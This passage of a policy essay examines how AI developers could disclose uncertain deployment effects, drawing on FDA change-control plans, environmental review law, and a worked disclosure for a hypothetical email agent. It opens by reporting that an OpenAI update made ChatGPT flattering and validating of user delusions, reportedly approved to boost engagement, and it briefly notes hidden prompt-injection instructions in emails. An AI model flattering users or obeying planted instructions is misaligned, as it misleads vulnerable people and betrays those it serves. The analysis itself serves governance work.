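OpenAI's flattering update also shows how a company can fail to foresee something it had the means to find out. The company later said, in a statement Willison (2025) quotes, that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus. Yet OpenAI already had much of the evidence, since the messages Chatterji and colleagues sampled go back to May 2024. Their later study showed that software could sort such messages without anyone reading private conversations.

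Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that for a time OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that some employees did see trouble coming, but management approved the update anyway to prioritize user engagement. If that account is right, the problem wasn't a lack of foresight.

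Companies have a motive to conclude that effects are unforeseeable, because looking for them costs money and a written warning can later become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer can also sign contracts that stop it from seeing how customers use its model, though a rule like the American one for new chemicals would still require it to report what it could reasonably find out.

Treating every surprise as negligence would be unfair, though. After something goes wrong, it is easy to find an employee who warned about it, but nobody counts the warnings about things that never happened. Drug companies and the FDA search for problems much more thoroughly than AI developers do, yet about a third of new drugs still surprised them. The employees who bet on ChatGPT's first week had no reason to ignore evidence, but all of them guessed far too low.

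A company's excuse that it couldn't foresee who would be affected is weak when it concerns the kinds of people, since environmental assessors rarely miss a kind of impact and Anthropic had banned surveillance long before it found the platform in Mali. The excuse is much stronger when it concerns how many people a completely new product will reach, or the particular country where someone will misuse it. A reviewer can test the claim by asking what the company searched, who searched and when they stopped.

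The excuse also gets weaker with each release. In 2022 OpenAI had no earlier chatbot of that size to learn from, but by October 2026 it was publishing figures on ChatGPT use by subject, region and age group. A developer with that much data can't plausibly claim to have no idea who will use its next model. It may not know how many letters from outsiders its users paste into the chatbot, but the software that sorts messages by subject could probably be adapted to estimate that.

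## What can a disclosure commit to when the effects are unknown?

A company that can't forecast how many people will use its system can limit how many it lets in. When OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000. If OpenAI had opened only that many accounts that week and put everyone else on a waiting list, it would have known the maximum number of users without a forecast.

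Like the watchlist rules in the *Bridges* case, this kind of promise is also easier to enforce than a forecast, because a company that promised to stop at 5,000 users and admitted 8,000 has clearly broken its promise. However, a company can promise only what it controls, so the mail company can promise to cap its number of customers but not the number of strangers who write to them.

A disclosure could commit to restricting the deployment, publishing known gaps and ranges for the effects, making a new disclosure after specified events, or getting approval for a set of future changes before making them. Many working examples come from medical devices because the FDA has had to regulate AI software that changes after approval.

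### Limiting who and what the system can reach

In a staged deployment, a company releases a system to a small, defined group and widens access only after a review. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) recommend staged release and gradual scaling, with a decision on whether to proceed before each major stage. Partnership on AI tells developers to return to the checklist in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* as a phased release progresses.

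Each stage can have its own disclosure, and the first can be very specific because the group is small. If the mail company starts with 5,000 customers, it can ask each of them whether they handle confidential letters. But this identifies only the customers. If each customer has 100 contacts, the pilot could also affect up to 500,000 outsiders.

The company could limit those effects too by restricting what the agent may act on. For the first month, the agent might answer only messages from other people in the pilot, so that both sides had agreed to take part. This would make the product less useful, but the company would learn how often the agent misdirects replies before exposing people outside the pilot to it. People who are only mentioned in the messages would still have no say.

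Tidepool Loop, an app that helps people with diabetes control an insulin pump, is a precedent for limiting the systems that software may connect to. Before clearing the app, the FDA reviewed the company's procedures and acceptance criteria for connecting further devices, including tests of cybersecurity and of how people use the app with those devices. Tidepool says it can therefore add pumps and glucose sensors without another filing, as long as it follows the agreed process. The pump itself still needs FDA clearance. The mail company could adopt a similar rule, connecting the agent to an online shop or booking system only after the operator of that shop or system had agreed and the agent had passed a fixed test.

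A small first group may not resemble later customers, as Snap found when teenagers started using its chatbot. A company with 400,000 people on its waiting list also has a strong commercial reason to interpret the pilot's results generously, so it should state before the pilot starts which results would justify letting more people in.

### Stating ranges and gaps

Medical software already gives doctors uncertain estimates in a usable form. Caption Health's software uses ultrasound images to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. In an example from the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the software shows a doctor an estimate of 59%, a predicted error of plus or minus six points, the word "Normal" and an 80% likelihood that this label is right. The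 predicted error depends on image quality. The company checked these error estimates against experts' readings for 186 patients.

Makers of this type of software must also describe on the label the situations in which it may fail, for example with poor images or certain groups of patients. The FDA added these requirements to its regulations in June 2026, in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026).

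An average can hide such failures. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs from CT scans. The newest version detected 44.6% of cases overall but only 11.8% among patients with well-preserved lung function. It detected 62.5% among 29 patients with no breathing test on record, but only eight of them had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 30.6% to 86.3%. A reader who saw only the 62.5% might conclude that the software works better without a breathing test.

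The mail company could calculate a similar range. Suppose its agent revealed data to the wrong person three times in 30,000 test messages. If the pilot sends 100,000 messages a day, the best estimate is ten leaks a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 29. A reviewer who would accept 50 leaks a day could approve the pilot on these figures.

That range accounts only for chance variation in the test, so the company should also describe the test messages, in case customers' real mailboxes are messier. The company could be tempted to publish a range so wide that it can't be wrong, such as "between zero and ten million people". Promising to suspend the agent if leaks exceed the top of the range would give it a reason to choose a realistic one.

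Some gaps in knowledge can't be quantified. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks they have identified even if they can't yet measure them. The mail company might write, "We do not know how debt collectors will respond to an agent that answers within a minute." A reviewer could then ask how and when the company plans to find out.

### Deciding in advance what requires a new disclosure

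A trigger is an event that obliges a company to update its disclosure. It might be a new group of users, a tenfold rise in use or a new capability. Partnership on AI gives examples of updates that call for renewed review, such as adding video to a text-only model or connecting a model to live databases.

The right threshold for a new disclosure depends on the limit it protects. The agent would reach the limit of 50 leaks a day with 25,000 customers at the best estimate of the leak rate, or with about 8,500 at the top of the range. If the company had to file again only after a tenfold rise, to 50,000 customers, the new disclosure would come too late in either case.

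American environmental law has long required agencies to supplement an environmental impact statement if they substantially change a project or significant new information appears. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a dam cited new evidence that it would muddy the river and harm fish. The Supreme Court held that an agency must write a supplement if part of the federal action still lies ahead and the new information shows significant effects that the agency hasn't considered, but needn't do so every time it learns something new. The Army's engineers won because they had examined the evidence and reasonably found it insufficient.

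An agency's duty to supplement its review ends when its action does. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to supplement its review of a land-use plan it had already approved, even though more people were driving off-road vehicles on the land. A similar rule for AI could end the duty at launch, when the best evidence of a system's effects starts to arrive. The duty to update an AI disclosure should instead last as long as the system is running.

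Agencies can also divide a review into tiers. They write a broad statement about a programme, such as solar power on federal land in several states, and then shorter statements for individual sites that refer back to the broad one. In 2023 Congress let agencies rely on a broad review for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After that, they must recheck its analysis and assumptions.

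Tiering would suit AI because the model's developer could write the broad statement and the mail company could add one about its agent. Five years would be far too long, since most leading models have a successor within a year. Each author might also leave the difficult part to the other. For example, the developer might write that deployers will assess the effects on patients, while the mail company assumes the developer already has.

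AI laws have weaker triggers for updates. The table shows whether each rule would require one if a system's users rose from 5,000 to 500,000 and nothing else changed.

| Rule | What triggers an update | Who decides first | Would the rise in users count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental supplement | A substantial change to the project, or significant new information | The agency, subject to review by a court | Probably, for a comparable change in a project that the agency hasn't finished |
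| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | A change in any of its six items | The deployer | Perhaps not, because no item requires a count of people |
| SB 53 transparency report | A new or substantially modified model | The developer | No, because the model is the same |

The European Commission's text of Article 27 requires a deployer to update its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) if it "considers" that an item has changed or is out of date. A bank that never checks for changes may therefore never update its assessment. A numerical trigger would make this less likely, because an authority could compare the number with the bank's records.

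California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a substantially modified model, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Developers can therefore wait until release to publish, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year. If they make a "material modification" to one, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the phrase.

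These triggers concern the model and the developer's procedures, so they could miss a change in how people use the model. If a company gave an unchanged model access to customers' mailboxes for the first time, it could argue that it hadn't modified the model.

Gradual growth can also fail to set off a trigger. If the mail company added 10% more customers every month, no single month would look like a substantial change, but after 25 months the company would have more than ten times as many customers. The trigger should therefore compare the current figure with the one in the last full disclosure.

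### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA can approve future changes to a medical device together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without another application, provided it follows the agreed method. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The table shows how Caption Health's authorised plan for its heart software covers each part, with an invented equivalent for the email agent.

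| Part | Heart software | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications: what the company may change | Train on more data; use more ultrasound views; improve how the software runs its algorithms; make them faster | Replace the model with a newer version from the same developer; add French and Spanish |
| Modification protocol: how it will make and test each change | The typical error, compared with experts' readings, must stay within 9.2 percentage points overall | No more than three leaks in 30,000 new test messages, for each language |
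| Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will control them | Look for new hazards from each change and record how the company deals with them | Check whether the new version misreads names or addresses, and whom this could expose |

The heart software's plan also requires a minimum share of new data in each test and limits how often Caption Health may reuse a test set. Without these rules, a company could keep testing new versions on the same data until one happened to do well. Caption Health must tell every customer about each new version and follow up until they have installed it. The manual must show the software's current performance and version history.

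The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes, each linked to a test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Under a similar rule, the mail company could replace its agent's model, but it couldn't turn a tool that drafts replies into one that sends them without asking. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Breaking an ordinary promise on a company's website rarely has such consequences.

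Fibresolve's makers have already used their plan. Version 1 examined only the CT scan, while version 2 also considers the patient's age, sex and breathing test. The plan committed the makers in advance to showing that version 2 was less than ten percentage points worse than version 1. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that version 2 detected 44.6% of cases, compared with 41.0% for version 1, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, compared with 86.6%. Version 2 passed, but the two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, and the small improvements could be due to chance.

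The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how version 2 would do with new patients. The maker also only had to show that the software detected more than 30% of cases. A plan can show that an update hasn't made a product much worse, even if the product wasn't very good to begin with.

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans, according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Researchers looked for four elements, the three parts and a way of notifying users, and found all four publicly reported for only 72% of the plans.

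The plans are also a poor fit for the most adaptable systems. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues point out that the plans cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. Such a plan wouldn't accommodate a model that keeps learning from new data, or an agent that consults a database other people keep updating. An email agent receives new material with every message, so a plan could cover changes to its software but not to its surroundings.

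The EU AI Act allows something similar for high-risk systems. A conformity assessment checks that such a system meets the Act's requirements. If a provider defines future changes in the first assessment, it doesn't need another when it makes them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. If regulators accepted a definition as broad as "improvements to performance", a provider could change almost anything without another assessment.

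### Objections to relying on commitments

Limits on use may have little effect once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Partnership on AI acknowledges that the developer can't then shut down systems that other people build with them. A developer can therefore run the model on its own servers at first and treat publishing the weights as requiring a full new disclosure. Regulators can still hold the mail company to its limits, regardless of who made the model inside its agent. But they can't stop an anonymous user who has downloaded a copy that way, so a reviewer considering an open release should assume that some people will ignore any conditions attached to it.

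Updates may also arrive after the harm. A trigger based on the number of leaks can't take effect until the agent has exposed somebody's data. But many triggers concern the company's own decisions, such as entering a new country or letting the agent send messages without approval, so the company can be required to file an update before acting. When a harm trigger is reached, the company should suspend the feature immediately and write the report afterwards. It should also tell anyone harmed in a pilot what happened and offer them a remedy, even if only a few people were affected.

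A company can also use the possibility of revision to excuse an incomplete first version. Snap called its early assessment a "live document" when the assessment still lacked the number of users. The FDA's procedure reduces this temptation, because the agency can authorise a device without its change plan if the plan is still inadequate. The manufacturer can then sell the device but has to apply separately for each significant change. An AI regulator could likewise approve a pilot and refuse any expansion until the company had filled the gaps it promised to investigate.

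A revised plan can also set a higher standard. By January 2025, Caption Health was on the third version of its plan for another product, which guides people as they take heart scans. According to FDA clearance documents (2025), the new plan allowed more views of the heart and support for mobile screens. It also added two tests, one of which checks whether the software still works for the non-expert users it is meant to help. Keeping every version public would let outsiders see whether a company's revisions added safeguards or only permissions.

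### A disclosure for the email agent

The mail company could combine these methods in a short disclosure for a three-month pilot. All the figures are invented.

| What the company expects | Status | Limit or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 adult customers in Ireland will use the agent. | Known | The company will file a new disclosure before adding customers or countries. |
| The agent will answer 200,000 to 500,000 outsiders, including patients, tenants and job applicants. | Estimated | It writes only to people who wrote first, and labels every reply. |
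| Messages will mention other people. Nobody has counted them. | Unknown | The agent skips mail from listed clinics and courts. The company will publish an estimate within six weeks. |
| The model's developer will receive message text and delete it after 30 days. | Known | A new recipient or longer storage requires a new disclosure. |
| The agent will reveal data to the wrong person 2 to 29 times a day. | Estimated | At 50 leaks in a day, automatic sending stops. |
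| Attackers may hide instructions in messages. Their success rate is unclear. | Unknown | The agent cannot forward mail or open address books. |
| Two Dublin data centres will send 100,000 messages a day to other companies' servers. | Estimated | Sending stops at 150,000 a day. |
| Correspondents may change how they write. | Unknown | An outside reviewer must report before the pilot expands. |

Even if the agent sent the maximum of 150,000 messages a day, the top of the estimated range would be about 44 leaks, which is below the number that stops automatic sending. A reviewer could check the customer cap and the message count against the company's records. The number of leaks would be harder to check, because the company will miss some unless it looks for them and gives recipients an easy way to report them.

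The third line offers the weakest protection, because a list of clinics will keep the agent away from a hospital's letter about a patient but not from an email in which the patient's sister describes the same illness.
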